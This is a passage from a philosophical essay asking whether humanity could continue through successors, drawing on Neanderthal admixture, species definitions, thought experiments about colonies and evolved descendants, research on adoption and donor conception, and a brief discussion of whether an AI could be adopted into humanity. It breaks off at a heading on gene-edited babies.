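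The small share of Neanderthal DNA in people today also doesn't show whether most Neanderthals were absorbed or died out. If a group of Neanderthals had joined a modern human population and everyone had then had equally many children, a 3 percent share would imply about one Neanderthal for every 32 modern humans. The original proportion was probably higher, because selection has removed some of the DNA. But this calculation leaves out the Neanderthals who never joined. Absorption is a fair description of how the population ended only if there were few of them. The Belgian and French remains seem to make it likelier that there were many, and that most Neanderthal groups died out. The Neanderthals who contributed DNA were also unrepresentative. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that, among the segments traced in 4,091 living people,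 about four times as many best matched western Neanderthals as matched eastern ones.

Whether Neanderthals were a separate species depends partly on the definition of a species. Those who call them *Homo neanderthalensis* point to their distinctive bodies, their long separation from us and the Neanderthal DNA that natural selection removed from mixed descendants. Those who include them in *Homo sapiens* reply that the two populations had fertile children several times over some 200,000 years. The answer affects whether we call their disappearance the end of a species or of a population within one, but either way they have the same living descendants, who resemble them little.

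### Did Neanderthals continue?

If descent is sufficient for continuation, Neanderthals have continued. They have billions of living descendants, probably far more than their own population ever reached. Even people with no detectable Neanderthal DNA probably descend from them, because in models of common ancestry everyone alive today has the same ancestors 5,000 years ago, many of whom had Neanderthal ancestors.

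Yet for some 40,000 years no community has lived as Neanderthals did, and no one has been born with a Neanderthal body. Most of us would say that Neanderthals are gone and that a little of their DNA survives in another population. Hull's comparison of a species to an organism suggests the same answer, since a person can die even though one of their kidneys lives on for decades in a transplant recipient.

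Anyone who thinks Neanderthals continued through us has to accept that humanity could continue through animals very unlike us. Suppose scientists breed a new kind of primate from chimpanzees, and it spreads across the Earth as humans dwindle. A few of the last humans have children with these primates, and those children's descendants spread through the population until 2 percent of its DNA comes from us. The primates have no language, and their bodies are hardly like ours. If 2 percent was enough for Neanderthals to continue, it is enough for humanity too, though I expect few people facing extinction would find that comforting.

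A defender of descent might fairly object that the loss of the Neanderthals' way of life doesn't show that they ended, since a population can change its way of life completely and still continue. The modern humans of 45,000 years ago also lived in ways that have vanished, and we don't usually say that humanity ended when people took up farming. But Neanderthals lost their way of life because their groups disappeared. Among modern humans, customs changed within groups that raised their own children, and farmers' bodies and most of their ancestry came from earlier modern humans.

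The people of Ranis are a harder case for the defender. They were modern humans, in a population of only a few hundred, and according to Sümer and colleagues they have no descendants today. The genetic evidence shows only that none of their DNA is detectable in later people, but a whole population is unlikely to have left lasting descendants without any detectable DNA. If descent decides what continues, the Neanderthals, who have living descendants, did better than this group of *Homo sapiens*. A defender can answer that the Ranis people's species survived through other groups while the Neanderthals' did not. That may well be right, but it relies on the survival of the species lineage rather than on having living descendants.

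Descent may still be necessary, but the primates' case shows that it isn't sufficient. The obvious candidate for a further requirement is a larger share of ancestry.

### How much ancestry would be enough?

Suppose a population continues an earlier one only if at least half of its ancestry comes from that earlier population. This rule gives plausible answers in the cases so far. Living people continue the modern humans of 50,000 years ago but not the Neanderthals, and the primates do not continue us.

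The rule that a population continues the earlier one that supplied most of its ancestry gives inconsistent results when mixing is repeated. Suppose a population takes in outsiders once every few thousand years, and the newcomers supply 10 percent of its ancestry each time. Each stage gets 90 percent of its ancestry from the one just before it, and so continues it under the rule. But the original population's share after n episodes is 0.9^n, which is 48 percent after seven, so the population no longer continues the original even though every stage continued the last. Raising or lowering the threshold only changes how soon this happens. The rule also implies that if three populations merge and each supplies a third of the ancestry, none of them continues, even if every family in all three had children and kept its customs.

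A low threshold would divide living people in indefensible ways. Since East Asians have slightly more Neanderthal DNA than Europeans, some figure between 1 and 2 percent would count Neanderthals as continuing in East Asia but not in Europe. Denisovans, another extinct group related to Neanderthals, contributed about 5.8 percent of the ancestry of people in Papua New Guinea by Pääbo's 2012 estimate, and up to 0.1 percent in East Asia. Denisovans would therefore meet a 5 percent threshold in Papua New Guinea but not in East Asia.

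Deciding which ancestry to count is no easier than deciding how much is enough. David Reich's preprint *Hypothesis* (2026) discusses evidence that Neanderthals were a mixture, with about 95 percent of their ancestry from an archaic population and about 5 percent from the lineage that led to modern humans. But their mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes separated from ours much more recently than the rest of their genome did, so these probably came from the modern human side. Neanderthals therefore continued the archaic population if descent is measured across the whole genome, but they continued our lineage if it is traced only through mothers or only through fathers.

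Still, a vague boundary can be useful. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, 2 percent may clearly be too little descent and 98 percent clearly enough, even with no exact threshold between them. A defender who argues this way gives up, perhaps wisely, the claim that any descent at all is sufficient. But vagueness does not help with the seven episodes of mixing. Each episode is a clear case of continuing, yet if the episodes go on long enough, the result is a clear failure to continue by the same standard. After 40 episodes, the original population's share is under 2 percent, about the same as the Neanderthal share in us.

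## When one species changes or splits into two

A species can end even if every generation has children and no outsiders join it. It may change gradually until biologists give later generations a new species name, or it may split into two populations that can no longer interbreed. In both cases, the later populations get all their ancestry from the original species, so there is no need to decide how large a share of ancestry is enough.

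### Ending by gradual change

When a species disappears by gradually turning into another, palaeontologists call it pseudoextinction. Frozen Evolution's *Pseudoextinction* explains that the average body changes over time until specialists class the later fossils as a new species, sometimes called a chronospecies. The original species did not really die out. Latin disappeared in much the same way, changing gradually until nobody grew up speaking it, although parents and children always understood each other.

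*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* distinguishes four processes. In budding, a new species branches off and the parent species persists. In bifurcation, two new species replace the parent. In anagenetic speciation, a single line changes until a new species replaces the old one. In extinction without replacement, the species leaves no descendants. The original species counts as extinct in every process except budding, although only extinction without replacement ends its line.

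Real histories can be harder to classify. Frozen Evolution describes a species made up of several populations, one of which changes into a new species while the others die out at about the same time. Unless fossils show the old and new forms living side by side, palaeontologists will probably see a gradual change and miss the extinction. Similarly, the people of one region could slowly become a new species while everyone else died childless. An unbroken line of parents and children would connect the new species to earlier humans, just as it would if the whole world had changed together, but most of humanity's populations would have died out.

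### Three ways to define a species

Biologists define a species in many ways. The philosopher John Wilkins had counted 28 definitions by 2018, according to Brigandt's *Biological Species*. Under the interbreeding definition, which textbooks call the biological species concept, a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with other groups. Under the ecological definition, it is a line of organisms that evolves separately from others and has its own niche, or way of surviving in its environment. Phylogenetic definitions rely on the branching tree of ancestry. In the German entomologist Willi Hennig's version, a species is the stretch of a branch between one split and the next.

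| Definition | One line changes gradually | One population splits |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | No direct answer, because distant generations never meet | Two species once the branches cannot interbreed |
| Ecological | The same species, even if its niche gradually shifts | Two species once the branches have different niches, even if they could interbreed |
| Phylogenetic (Hennig) | The same species, however much it changes | The parent species ends and two new ones begin |

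The University of Maryland's *Fossil Species* points out that nobody can test whether fossil animals could interbreed. Biologists can still ask whether two stages of a line could have interbred if they had lived at the same time. Kitcher's *In Mendel's Mirror* attributes essentially this test to the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. The test allows a line to become a new species without splitting, but it gives no clear place to draw the boundary when change is gradual. Kitcher reports that some taxonomists have been grateful for gaps in the fossil record, which let them divide a line that would otherwise look continuous.

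Most biologists and philosophers now accept several definitions of a species and choose among them according to purpose. In Brigandt's example, the Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered species under one definition and part of a larger species that is in no danger under another. A conservationist may reasonably choose the first definition in order to protect the fish. But someone who picks a definition because it implies that humanity has survived must already have another reason for thinking it has.

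### Why interbreeding does not carry along a chain

Suppose three populations, A, B and C, live around a mountain range. Each has a score for its genetic makeup, and two populations can have fertile children only if their scores differ by five or less. A scores 0, B scores 3 and C scores 6. A can breed with B, and B can breed with C, but A and C are six points apart and cannot breed. This is the structure of a ring species. If A and C meet on the far side of the mountains, they will behave as separate species, even though genes can still pass between them through B. Real genetic differences do not add up this neatly, but the problem doesn't depend on the numbers.

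Being the same species should be a transitive relation, meaning that if A is the same species as B, and B is the same species as C, then A is the same species as C. The ability to interbreed is not transitive, so it can't be all there is to being the same species.

The same pattern appears over time. Each of our ancestors was so like her parents that no biologist would have put them in different species. But far enough back, those ancestors were apes and, earlier still, fish, with which no human could have had children. If every child belongs to the same species as its parents, and being the same species is transitive, then humans are the same species as those fish.

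Few biologists would accept that conclusion, and the usual way to avoid it is to treat species boundaries as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that speciation is nearly always so gradual that there is no principled way to draw a precise line between one species and the next. There was no first human whose parents were not human, just as there was no first Italian speaker whose parents spoke only Latin. If our descendants slowly become another species, there will also be no last human, and no generation will have reason to think that humanity ended with its parents.

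### Hennig's convention

Hennig avoided drawing a line through gradual change by treating only splits as boundaries between species. Under his convention, a species remains the same species, however much it changes, until it splits. A split also takes many generations, but it at least produces two populations that biologists can compare.

Kitcher argues against the idea that a species cannot end by changing. He imagines a world in which single-celled organisms evolved into humans along a line that never split into two species. At each point where the line divided in our own history, a catastrophe wiped out the other branch before it could become a separate species. Under Hennig's convention, the single cells and the humans in this world belong to one species. Kitcher says many people find this result counterintuitive or even insane.

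Kitcher then supposes that one of the catastrophes comes a little later, just after the doomed branch has lost the ability to interbreed with the main line. Hennig would now have to divide the main line into two species, although every organism on it is the same as in the original story. Kitcher objects that whether two stages of a line belong to the same species should depend only on those stages and the direct relations between them, not on events on another branch.

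Biologists have also disputed Hennig's claim that a parent species cannot survive a split. Edward Wiley thought it could survive if only a small group broke away and the main population kept nearly all its variety. If a flood had killed the small group early on, the main population would have evolved in the same way, at least at first, and nobody would have said it had become a new species. *Biological Essentialism* (Devitt, 2023) quotes a similar suggestion from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that when one branch is much larger, the old species survives as that branch. Small offshoots are probably common in nature. Devitt also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that many evolutionary biologists recognise a new species only when the organisms have changed.

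Hennig's convention is a poor guide to whether anything has been lost, because a species can "go extinct" under it without any of its members dying or changing. Biologists may still have good reason to use it, since it keeps the tree of life tidy.

### A colony cut off from Earth

Suppose ten thousand people settle a planet around another star and then lose contact with Earth. Hundreds of thousands of years later, their descendants can no longer have children with people on Earth. Both populations still have language, families and science. Does humanity continue through both, one, or neither?

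If people on Earth have hardly changed, Wiley would say that they are still *Homo sapiens* and that the colonists are a new species. Under Hennig's convention, both populations are new species, so *Homo sapiens* has ended on Earth because of changes in people whom nobody on Earth has met. If a plague had killed the colonists just before they became a separate species, *Homo sapiens* would have survived. People on Earth would have no reason to be relieved by news of that plague, so the survival of a species in Hennig's sense isn't what they care about when they hope humanity survives.

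The case is harder if the original population divides into two roughly equal halves and both change. Using the same scores as before, suppose the common ancestors are at 3, Earth's population drifts to 0, and the colony's drifts to 6. Each population is only three points from the ancestors and could have had children with them, but the two are six points apart and cannot have children with each other. Kitcher calls this kind of division "dumbbell allopatry" and presents it as a problem for everyone who thinks of species as historical individuals.

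Neither population has changed enough from its ancestors to be a new species, but the two differ enough from each other to be separate species. They cannot both be the same species as their ancestors, because then they would be the same species as each other. If the colony had died out early, Earth's population would have been a slightly changed *Homo sapiens*. Its status therefore depends on whether people light years away survive, which Kitcher thinks should not matter.

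Devitt replies that we should separate which group an organism belongs to from whether that group is a species. The people on Earth belong to the same population whether or not the colony survives, even if its survival would change how biologists rank that population. His example is the British red grouse, which biologists once classed as a species and now class as a subspecies. The birds did not stop being red grouse. This distinction shows why a change in rank need not matter to the people concerned. It doesn't settle when a group should count as a species, which Devitt says isn't his concern.

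If humanity splits into two populations, both continue it under the genealogical version of the descent criterion, and whether one does so doesn't depend on the other. This seems right. Two populations can't each be identical to one earlier population, but continuing something doesn't require being identical to it. If a woman has two daughters, her family can continue through both. If one daughter dies childless, the family continues through the other, whose relation to her mother hasn't changed.

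Someone who thinks that only one population can continue humanity needs a way to choose between them. If the choice depends on size, a famine on Earth could make the colony the one that continues humanity. Choosing Earth because humans began there relies on location rather than descent, and choosing the population that has changed less relies on resemblance. The view that neither continues humanity is odder still, since it implies that humanity ended only because both populations survived, and would have continued if either had died out early.

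The inability to interbreed may also be less important than it sounds. Kitcher describes two species of sea urchin that, as far as he knows, stay separate only because the sperm of one cannot bind to the jelly around the other's eggs. If the water contains the enzyme trypsin, the sperm can bind and hybrids result. Earth's people and the colonists might likewise be able to conceive together only with a fertility clinic's help. Whether they were one species or two could then depend on the state of medicine.

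Rare visits between the planets would raise a similar problem. Biologists often treat widely separated populations as one species because a few migrants move between them, but they also accept that two species can remain distinct despite occasional interbreeding. Kitcher asks why a small exchange of genes should make populations one species in the first case but not the second. If a ship carried a few people between Earth and the colony every thousand years, it might be unclear how many species there were, but both populations would clearly be descended from us.

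### Is there a limit to how much a line can change?

So far, descent has given better answers than species membership, because it lets humanity continue through gradual change and through both branches of a split. But descent sets no limit on how far the change can go. Brigandt describes evolutionary change within a species as unlimited in principle. He also complains that philosophers who treat species as individuals have never explained what makes a species the same individual over evolutionary time.

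Suppose the colonists' planet has warm, shallow seas full of food. Because brains use a lot of energy, the colonists' descendants evolve smaller ones over hundreds of millions of years. They lose language and then reason. Eventually they lose their nervous systems and live like sponges, attached to rocks and feeling nothing. Each generation is almost exactly like its parents, and every generation descends from us.

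If descent is sufficient for continuing humanity, these animals continue it. Their claim to continue humanity is stronger than the claim of people today to continue the Neanderthals, since all of the animals' ancestry comes from humans. A defender of the criterion can again reply that humanity has continued but lost its value, though here its continuation may be worth nothing even to the animals themselves.

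The defender could instead say that the line stopped continuing humanity at some point, even if the boundary is vague. But the defender must then explain why the sponge-like animals fall beyond it. The obvious reasons are that they cannot think or feel and have nothing like a human body or life, all of which compare the animals with us. Bostrom's definition of humanity would also exclude them for lack of intelligence, without reference to their parents.

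Requiring each generation to closely resemble the one before it would limit the speed of change and rule out a sudden jump from humans to something else. It would not rule out the line that leads to the sponge-like animals, in which every generation closely resembles the last. Close resemblance, like the ability to interbreed, is not transitive, so small differences can add up to a large one.

One can still hold that continuing humanity requires both descent and resemblance. That position is consistent and gives sensible answers about the colony and the sponge-like animals, but it gives descent a smaller role. If a line of descendants stops counting once it loses reason and feeling, a defender of this position needs to explain why beings with reason and feeling but no human ancestors should not count either.

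### Must each generation endorse the next?

A defender might answer that the sponge-like animals fail to continue humanity because nobody chose them. On this view, a line of descent continues humanity only while each generation endorses the next. Parents must be able to see what their children are like and accept them as continuing humanity, even if they don't approve of everything their children do.

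This condition has some appeal because it distinguishes changes that people would welcome from changes that merely happen to them, and it doesn't tie the future to a fixed list of human traits. People might come to live much longer or think in ways we can't, and each generation might welcome the change. A line would also no longer count as continuing humanity once its members lost the ability to reason, because beings that cannot reflect cannot endorse anyone.

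Yet a long decline could pass the test for most of its course. Suppose each generation has 1 percent less of some ability than its parents had, and parents regard so small a loss as unimportant. About 37 percent of the original ability is left after 100 generations, and about 5 percent after 300. Endorsement is not transitive either, because every generation may have endorsed the next even though the first would have been horrified by the last.

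The defender could require each generation to endorse all the later ones. That would prevent the decline, but it would also give the earliest generation a permanent veto. Many people in the Middle Ages would have been appalled by a world in which most people did not share their religion, but we don't think humanity ended when their descendants abandoned it. We could ask what people would have endorsed if they had been better informed and more open-minded, but then we have to decide which of their values to keep. We would most likely keep their wish that later people be able to reason, care about one another and live well, and the criterion would then depend on resemblance again.

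The claim that endorsement ends when reason is lost has the same weakness. It excludes the sponge-like animals because they lack our ability to reason. Someone could require that ability directly, without asking whether any parent approved.

Endorsement also does not depend on birth. Parents can accept an adopted child as fully as a biological one, and a generation could accept successors it had built or found. If endorsement is what allows a changing line to continue humanity, a defender of the descent criterion still has to explain why endorsement should count only when parents give it to their biological children.

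## Adopted and donor-conceived children

A couple who adopt a daughter will usually say that their family continues through her, although she descends from neither of them. A father whose son was conceived with donor sperm will usually say the same of his son. If a family can continue without biological descent, perhaps humanity can too. Whether that inference works depends partly on what makes a child someone's own.

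### What makes someone a parent

Suppose Dev and Ella want a child but cannot conceive. Ana donates an egg, Ben donates sperm, and Cora carries the pregnancy. Dev and Ella separate soon after the birth, and Dev's sister Fay raises the child. Which of these six people have a parent's rights and responsibilities? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) sets out several accounts of parenthood, which give different answers.

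On the genetic account, the child's parents are Ana and Ben, whose egg and sperm she came from. One argument for this account is that people own their genetic material and so have a claim to the child who develops from it. But if people own themselves, the child owns herself, and the material that formed her body in the womb came from Cora, who carried her. A better argument is that men do not become pregnant, so a genetic tie seems the most plausible explanation of how a man becomes a father. If that tie is enough to make a man a parent, it should be enough for a woman too.

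Cora is the mother on the gestational account, because she bore the effort and risk of pregnancy and already has a close relationship with the baby at birth. This account doesn't easily explain how men become fathers, so some philosophers extend it to everyone who does the work of raising the child, including Fay. On this wider caregiving account, adoptive parents are parents for the same reason as anyone else, whereas the genetic account implies that adoption is a different kind of relationship.

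The intentional account favours Dev and Ella because they brought everyone together to have a child. Its supporters give the example of Bruce, who stores sperm for his own later use. The sperm bank mistakes it for a donor's, and a woman he has never met uses it to have a child. Many people doubt that Bruce has any parental claim. But suppose a couple conceive by accident, plan to give the baby up, and change their minds 15 minutes after the birth. The account implies that for those 15 minutes they were no more its parents than anyone else, which is hard to believe.

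Some other philosophers say that a child's parents are the people who caused the child to exist, but that could include a friend who introduced the couple. Others say that the parents are whoever would best serve the child's interests, which might justify reassigning newborns. Pluralists accept more than one basis for parenthood, though nobody has yet worked out such a view in depth.

This disagreement creates a problem for the descent criterion, because genealogical descent depends on who counts as a parent. If caregivers count, an adopted daughter's line traces back through the people who raised her, and descent need not be biological. A defender of the criterion must therefore mean biological parents, and then decide whether Cora, who contributed her body but no DNA, is one of them.

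### Adoption in law

Legislators have often let adoption replace birth almost completely as the basis for legal parentage. In England and Wales, the Adoption and Children Act 2002 treats an adopted person as the child of the adopters and of nobody else. If her adoptive parents die without a will, an adopted daughter inherits from them as a biological daughter would, but she can no longer inherit in this way from her birth parents. The Act makes a few exceptions. Adoption does not entitle anyone to inherit a peerage, and adopted people still may not marry their close genetic relatives.

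Ancient Romans often adopted grown men as heirs. The adopted man passed from his father's legal authority to the adopter's and usually took the new family's name. Julius Caesar adopted his great-nephew, the future emperor Augustus, in his will, and Augustus later adopted his stepson Tiberius. Nerva adopted Trajan in AD 97, and the next three emperors, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius, also came to power as adopted sons. None of the emperors who adopted these four had a living biological son. Marcus Aurelius had one, Commodus, and left him the empire. Roman emperors seem to have regarded an adopted son mostly as a substitute for a biological one, though he could inherit everything.

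Law can settle who inherits, but it has less authority over who counts as family. If a parliament gave an AI system the inheritance rights of a daughter, people would still disagree about whether it was anyone's child. We find adoption law convincing because it recognises a relationship we already think is real.

### Do children need to know their genetic relatives?

Even if parents can do without a genetic tie, their children may lose something without one. In *Family History*, Velleman (2005) argues that people who use anonymous donors to create a child knowingly deprive that child of a basic good. He says that much of what we know about ourselves can't be put into words. We recognise our own manner and temperament as we recognise a face, without being able to list the features. A mirror is little help, because we pose in front of it. Biological parents and siblings give us the nearest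 thing to a candid outside view of ourselves, and their lives show what people like us can become.

Velleman adds that family history gives meaning to a life. His great-grandmother Golda signed his grandfather's birth certificate with an x, and three generations later Velleman writes essays for a living. He sees his career as part of the family's search for something better.

Velleman objects to creating a child in order to raise it apart from a biological parent. Adoption is different because the child already exists and needs someone to bring it up. He also grants that his children could have received their cultural inheritance from anyone who had reared the people who reared them. Attitudes and customs can pass down the generations through upbringing, whether or not the people who raise the children are their biological parents.

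Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, replies as a philosopher and as the mother of two adopted children whose birth families she knows. She points out that we also learn about ourselves from friends, adoptive relatives and characters in novels. She adds that we could not tell which people were like us unless we already knew something about ourselves.

Haslanger adds that the resemblances people notice depend on what they expect. A friend once told her that her son Isaac looked like her. Nobody had said so before, and the friend thought this was because Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white. The friend said her own sons looked nothing like her, but people told her all the time that they did.

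Velleman admits that he is speculating when he traces his character to Golda and her husband, who died long before he was born. Haslanger answers that an adopted person can build a similar family story from the information that birth parents often leave.

Velleman also appeals to the fact that nearly every society has raised children among their kin. Haslanger compares this to the argument, which John Stuart Mill rejected, that the subordination of women was justified because it was universal. A practice can be universal for reasons that do not justify it. For example, until recently babies needed breast milk, and the nearest source was usually their mother.

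Haslanger accepts that not knowing one's relatives can be a disadvantage in a society that expects everyone to know them. She compares this to Adam Smith's remark that an eighteenth-century labourer needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. She would prefer to remedy the disadvantage by changing the expectation.

The research she cites does not clearly support either side. Adult adoptees functioned much like their non-adopted friends. Those who had searched for their birth families had lower self-esteem and more depression than those who had not, but it is unclear whether the unhappiness led to the search or resulted from it. Another study found that the need for a sense of genetic connection appeared strong but did not necessarily mean wanting a relationship. Most adoptees who found their birth mothers stayed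 closer to their adoptive mothers.

Daniel Groll defends a weaker claim than Velleman's. According to *Groll on Bionormativity and the Value of Genetic Knowledge*, he argues that knowing one's genetic parents will probably benefit a child, and that parents, who can foresee this, therefore have a reason to make the knowledge available. The reviewer, who met their own biological family at twenty after a closed adoption, agrees with the conclusion but not with every step. Groll's claim seems to fit the evidence better than the claim that such knowledge is indispensable or the claim that it is worthless. But it concerns what is good for the child, and an adopted child can badly want to know where she came from and still be fully her adoptive parents' daughter.

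### Why want a genetic child?

In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, Rulli (2014) assumes for the sake of argument that people have a duty to adopt a child who needs a home, and considers whether parents' reasons for wanting a genetic tie could outweigh that duty. She examines eight reasons and finds that only the wish to experience pregnancy might be weighty enough.

Some parents want a child who looks like them. Rulli imagines that doctors could predict that a particular adopted child would resemble the parents more than any child they conceived. She doubts that such parents would then adopt. They want the genetic tie and take resemblance as a sign of it, so resemblance can't explain why the tie matters.

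Others want something of themselves to outlast them. Having children is a poor way to preserve one's genome, since a person's DNA soon thins out among their descendants. It is a much better way to pass on values, customs and a language, but adopted children can inherit all of these too.

Rulli takes most seriously the idea that the genetic tie between parent and child matters for its own sake. If a hospital accidentally swaps two babies, most of us think that both couples have gone home with the wrong child, even if all four adults would be excellent parents. But if a couple has one genetic and one adopted child, a tie that important might also justify giving the genetic child more, which Rulli regards as reprehensible. She concludes that because the tie makes no difference to how parents should treat their children, it cannot be important enough to override a duty to adopt.

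That conclusion is too quick, because a preference can properly guide the choice of a relationship but have no place within it. A woman may care a great deal about marrying someone who shares her religion, yet have no reason to love her husband less if he later loses his faith. Similarly, people might prefer successors who descend from humans while the choice is still open, yet owe just as much to other successors once they exist.

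### How children fare without genetic ties

If care depended heavily on shared genes, families without them should do noticeably worse. Rulli cites a meta-analysis of 39 studies, which found that children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached as non-adopted children. Another meta-analysis, of 62 studies, found no difference in IQ between adopted children and non-adopted peers. Some studies report slightly more behavioural problems among adoptees in middle childhood and early adolescence, but the difference disappears by about age 15.

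Donor conception and surrogacy are informative because they separate ties between parent and child that usually go together. The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues began following British families around 2000, when the children were about a year old. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (2023) compared 65 families that had used surrogacy (22), egg donation (17) or sperm donation (26) with 52 that had conceived without assistance. At age 20, the two groups did not differ in psychological adjustment or in the quality of the young adults' relationships with their mothers. Relationships tended to be better in families where parents had told the child about the donor or surrogate before the age of seven.

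The samples were small and many families had dropped out, so the study could have missed modest differences. It also focused on mothers, and mothers who used donated sperm are still genetically related to their children, so the 17 egg-donation families are the clearest test of a missing genetic tie between mother and child. Still, if that tie were essential to a good relationship, even a study this small should have shown it.

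*Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), by Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell, compared how much different kinds of parents invest in their children. It used an American survey of about 13,000 households with a child in first grade, including 161 with two adoptive parents. The survey covered spending on things like books and computers, time spent on shared activities, and involvement with the child's school. Adoptive parents invested more than any other group, partly because they were richer and better educated. After adjustment for such differences, they invested about as much as two biological parents and generally more than single parents or stepfamilies. The result shows that people can invest fully in children who share none of their recent ancestry. It doesn't show how an average adult would treat an unrelated child, because agencies screen adopters and most adopters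 badly want a child.

The most troubling evidence on the other side comes from stepfamilies. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that stepfathers in Canada beat children under five to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers, though such killings are very rare in both kinds of family. Daly and Wilson explained the difference by kin selection, the evolutionary tendency to favour relatives.

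Critics have questioned both the figure and the explanation. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials are more likely to recognise a death as abuse when a stepfather is involved. Swedish researchers found no excess risk to stepchildren in their country's homicide records, but Daly and Wilson replied that the analysis had not properly adjusted for age. Very young children are the most likely to be killed and the least likely to have a stepparent. Gavin Nobes and his colleagues (2019) used newer British data to estimate that young stepchildren faced about 16 times the risk, or about six times after adjusting for the fathers' ages. The original figure was probably far too high as a general estimate, but stepchildren do seem to face some extra risk.

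Adoptive families help explain the higher risk in stepfamilies, because adoptive parents also lack a genetic tie to the child. A Dutch national study by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) found more maltreatment than expected in stepfamilies but less than expected in adoptive families, so the lack of a genetic tie can't be enough on its own to put a child in danger. A stepfather often joins a family because he wants to live with the child's mother, whereas adoptive parents have chosen the child and been approved by an agency. Shared genes may make care more likely where nothing else secures it, but commitment and screening can also make it more likely.

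### From families to humanity

A child can therefore be fully ours without sharing our genes. But every adopted child in these studies was descended from humans, and adoption only moved the child from one human family to another. So the studies don't show that successors without human ancestors could also be fully ours.

If every couple in a village exchanged newborns with the couple next door, no parents would raise their own genetic child, but the village's next generation would still descend entirely from the last. So even if each family could do without genetic descent, it doesn't follow that the whole population could. Similarly, granting citizenship to immigrants shows that citizens need not be born in the country, but not that a citizen could be anything other than a person.

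A better test would be the adoption of a child from outside the human lineage. Suppose the settlers described earlier, who match us gene for gene but evolved on another planet, leave a baby girl on Earth, and a human couple adopt her. She grows up in their family, becomes a nurse and has children with a human man. People discover where she came from only after she dies. It would be very strange if this discovery showed that she had never been one of us.

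A defender of descent can accept that one outsider may join humanity, since her children have a human father, but deny that a population of outsiders can continue it. Suppose a disease has left every human infertile, and the last generation adopts thousands of settler babies. The children grow up speaking our languages, look after their parents in old age and bury them. They keep running the schools and hospitals and have children of their own, though by then no one alive has a human ancestor.

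A defender of the descent criterion must say that humanity ended when the last human died. This position is consistent, and it is true of *Homo sapiens* if Hull is right about species. But these children seem to have a much better claim to continue humanity than the speechless people, who descend from us but have lost language and reason. If so, descent is not strictly necessary, though much of the example's force comes from the settlers' having human bodies and minds. AI systems would not have human bodies and might not have minds much like ours, so the example can't simply be extended to them.

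### Could we adopt an AI?

The best reply on behalf of AI successors is that adoption works because parents care for a child, bring it up and come to recognise it as theirs, while the child comes to recognise them, rather than because they share biology. If an AI system could take part in such a relationship, its lack of human ancestors might matter as little as the lack of shared biology does for the girl in Leeds. The economist Robin Hanson's claim that AIs are already our descendants rests on cultural inheritance and doesn't depend on this reply.

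Care requires someone who can benefit from it. Rulli observes elsewhere that adoption usually meets a need all children have for a family. To benefit from care, an AI would need interests of its own, so that its life could go well or badly for it. If it has none, people can maintain it and become attached to it, as they do with a house, but they can't care for it for its own sake.

The upbringing would also have to be partly for the AI's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents as custodians whose duties aim at the child's welfare, and whose authority shrinks as the child becomes able to make its own decisions. Training an AI system to be useful to customers is closer to preparing someone for a job. Rulli argues that good parents must be ready to accept a child whose talents and interests disappoint them. A developer who retrains a system whenever its behaviour is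 unwelcome does not show it that acceptance, and may be right not to, since an AI with bad values could do far more damage than a child who disappoints its parents. Adopting an AI would mean eventually giving up control of it, and nobody should agree to that without strong evidence about what it would do.

Whether an AI recognizes us as its parents is harder to establish. A system trained on human writing can call its makers "mother" and "father" because training made those words likely, and a company could train it to say the same to a stranger. We judge children's recognition partly by what they do when affection requires sacrifice or when they are free to leave. An AI's recognition would be convincing only if it persisted in similar circumstances and nobody had simply built it in.

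If an AI population took humanity's place, at least some of its members would have to recognise their connection to us for the comparison with adoption to be persuasive. Not every member would need to, since parents also adopt children with severe cognitive disabilities who may never be able to return their recognition, and those children still belong. But other people keep up the language and customs around those children, and a population that had replaced humanity would have to do that for itself.

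No single company or government can adopt an AI on humanity's behalf the way a couple can adopt a child into their own family. People would have to widely recognize the AI as part of humanity, which would probably take generations.

Even then, adoption would be a reason to let AI systems join humanity, not to let them replace it. Families don't normally adopt a child to replace the children they have. The emperor Claudius adopted his stepson Nero in AD 50, although he already had a younger son, Britannicus. Nero became emperor four years later, and Britannicus died within months. The Roman historian Tacitus says Nero had him poisoned. Although the adoption made Nero a lawful heir, it gave Britannicus no reason to welcome him.

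## Children with edited genomes

A child with an edited genome gets nearly all of her DNA from her parents, whereas an adopted child usually gets none from the people who raise her. But a scientist has changed part of the edited child's DNA, and she may pass the change on to her own children. If heavy editing could one day produce beings who no longer continue humanity, it couldn't be because they lack human parents.

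### How germline editing works

Most gene therapies change only some of a patient's body cells, such as those that make blood, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline editing changes an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo. If it works as intended, every cell that grows from the embryo carries the change, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm.

The best-known gene-editing tool is CRISPR-Cas9. Scientists design a short guide molecule to match one stretch of DNA. The guide leads a protein called Cas9 to that stretch, and the protein cuts both strands. *Gene-edited babies* (Wang and Yang, 2019) describes two ways the cell may then repair the break. It may rejoin the loose ends, often gaining or losing a few DNA letters, which can disable the gene. Or it may copy a template, which lets scientists choose the new sequence. Repair from a template is much harder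 to bring about in embryos, so disabling a gene is easier than correcting one.

Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and even a cut in the right place can cause large deletions or the loss of a whole chromosome. Cas9 may also keep cutting after the embryo begins to divide, leaving different cells with different edits. Testing a few cells from an embryo can't rule out this problem, called mosaicism. A newer technique, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two new studies used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists warned that significant obstacles remain before anyone could safely edit an embryo meant for pregnancy.

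### He Jiankui's experiment

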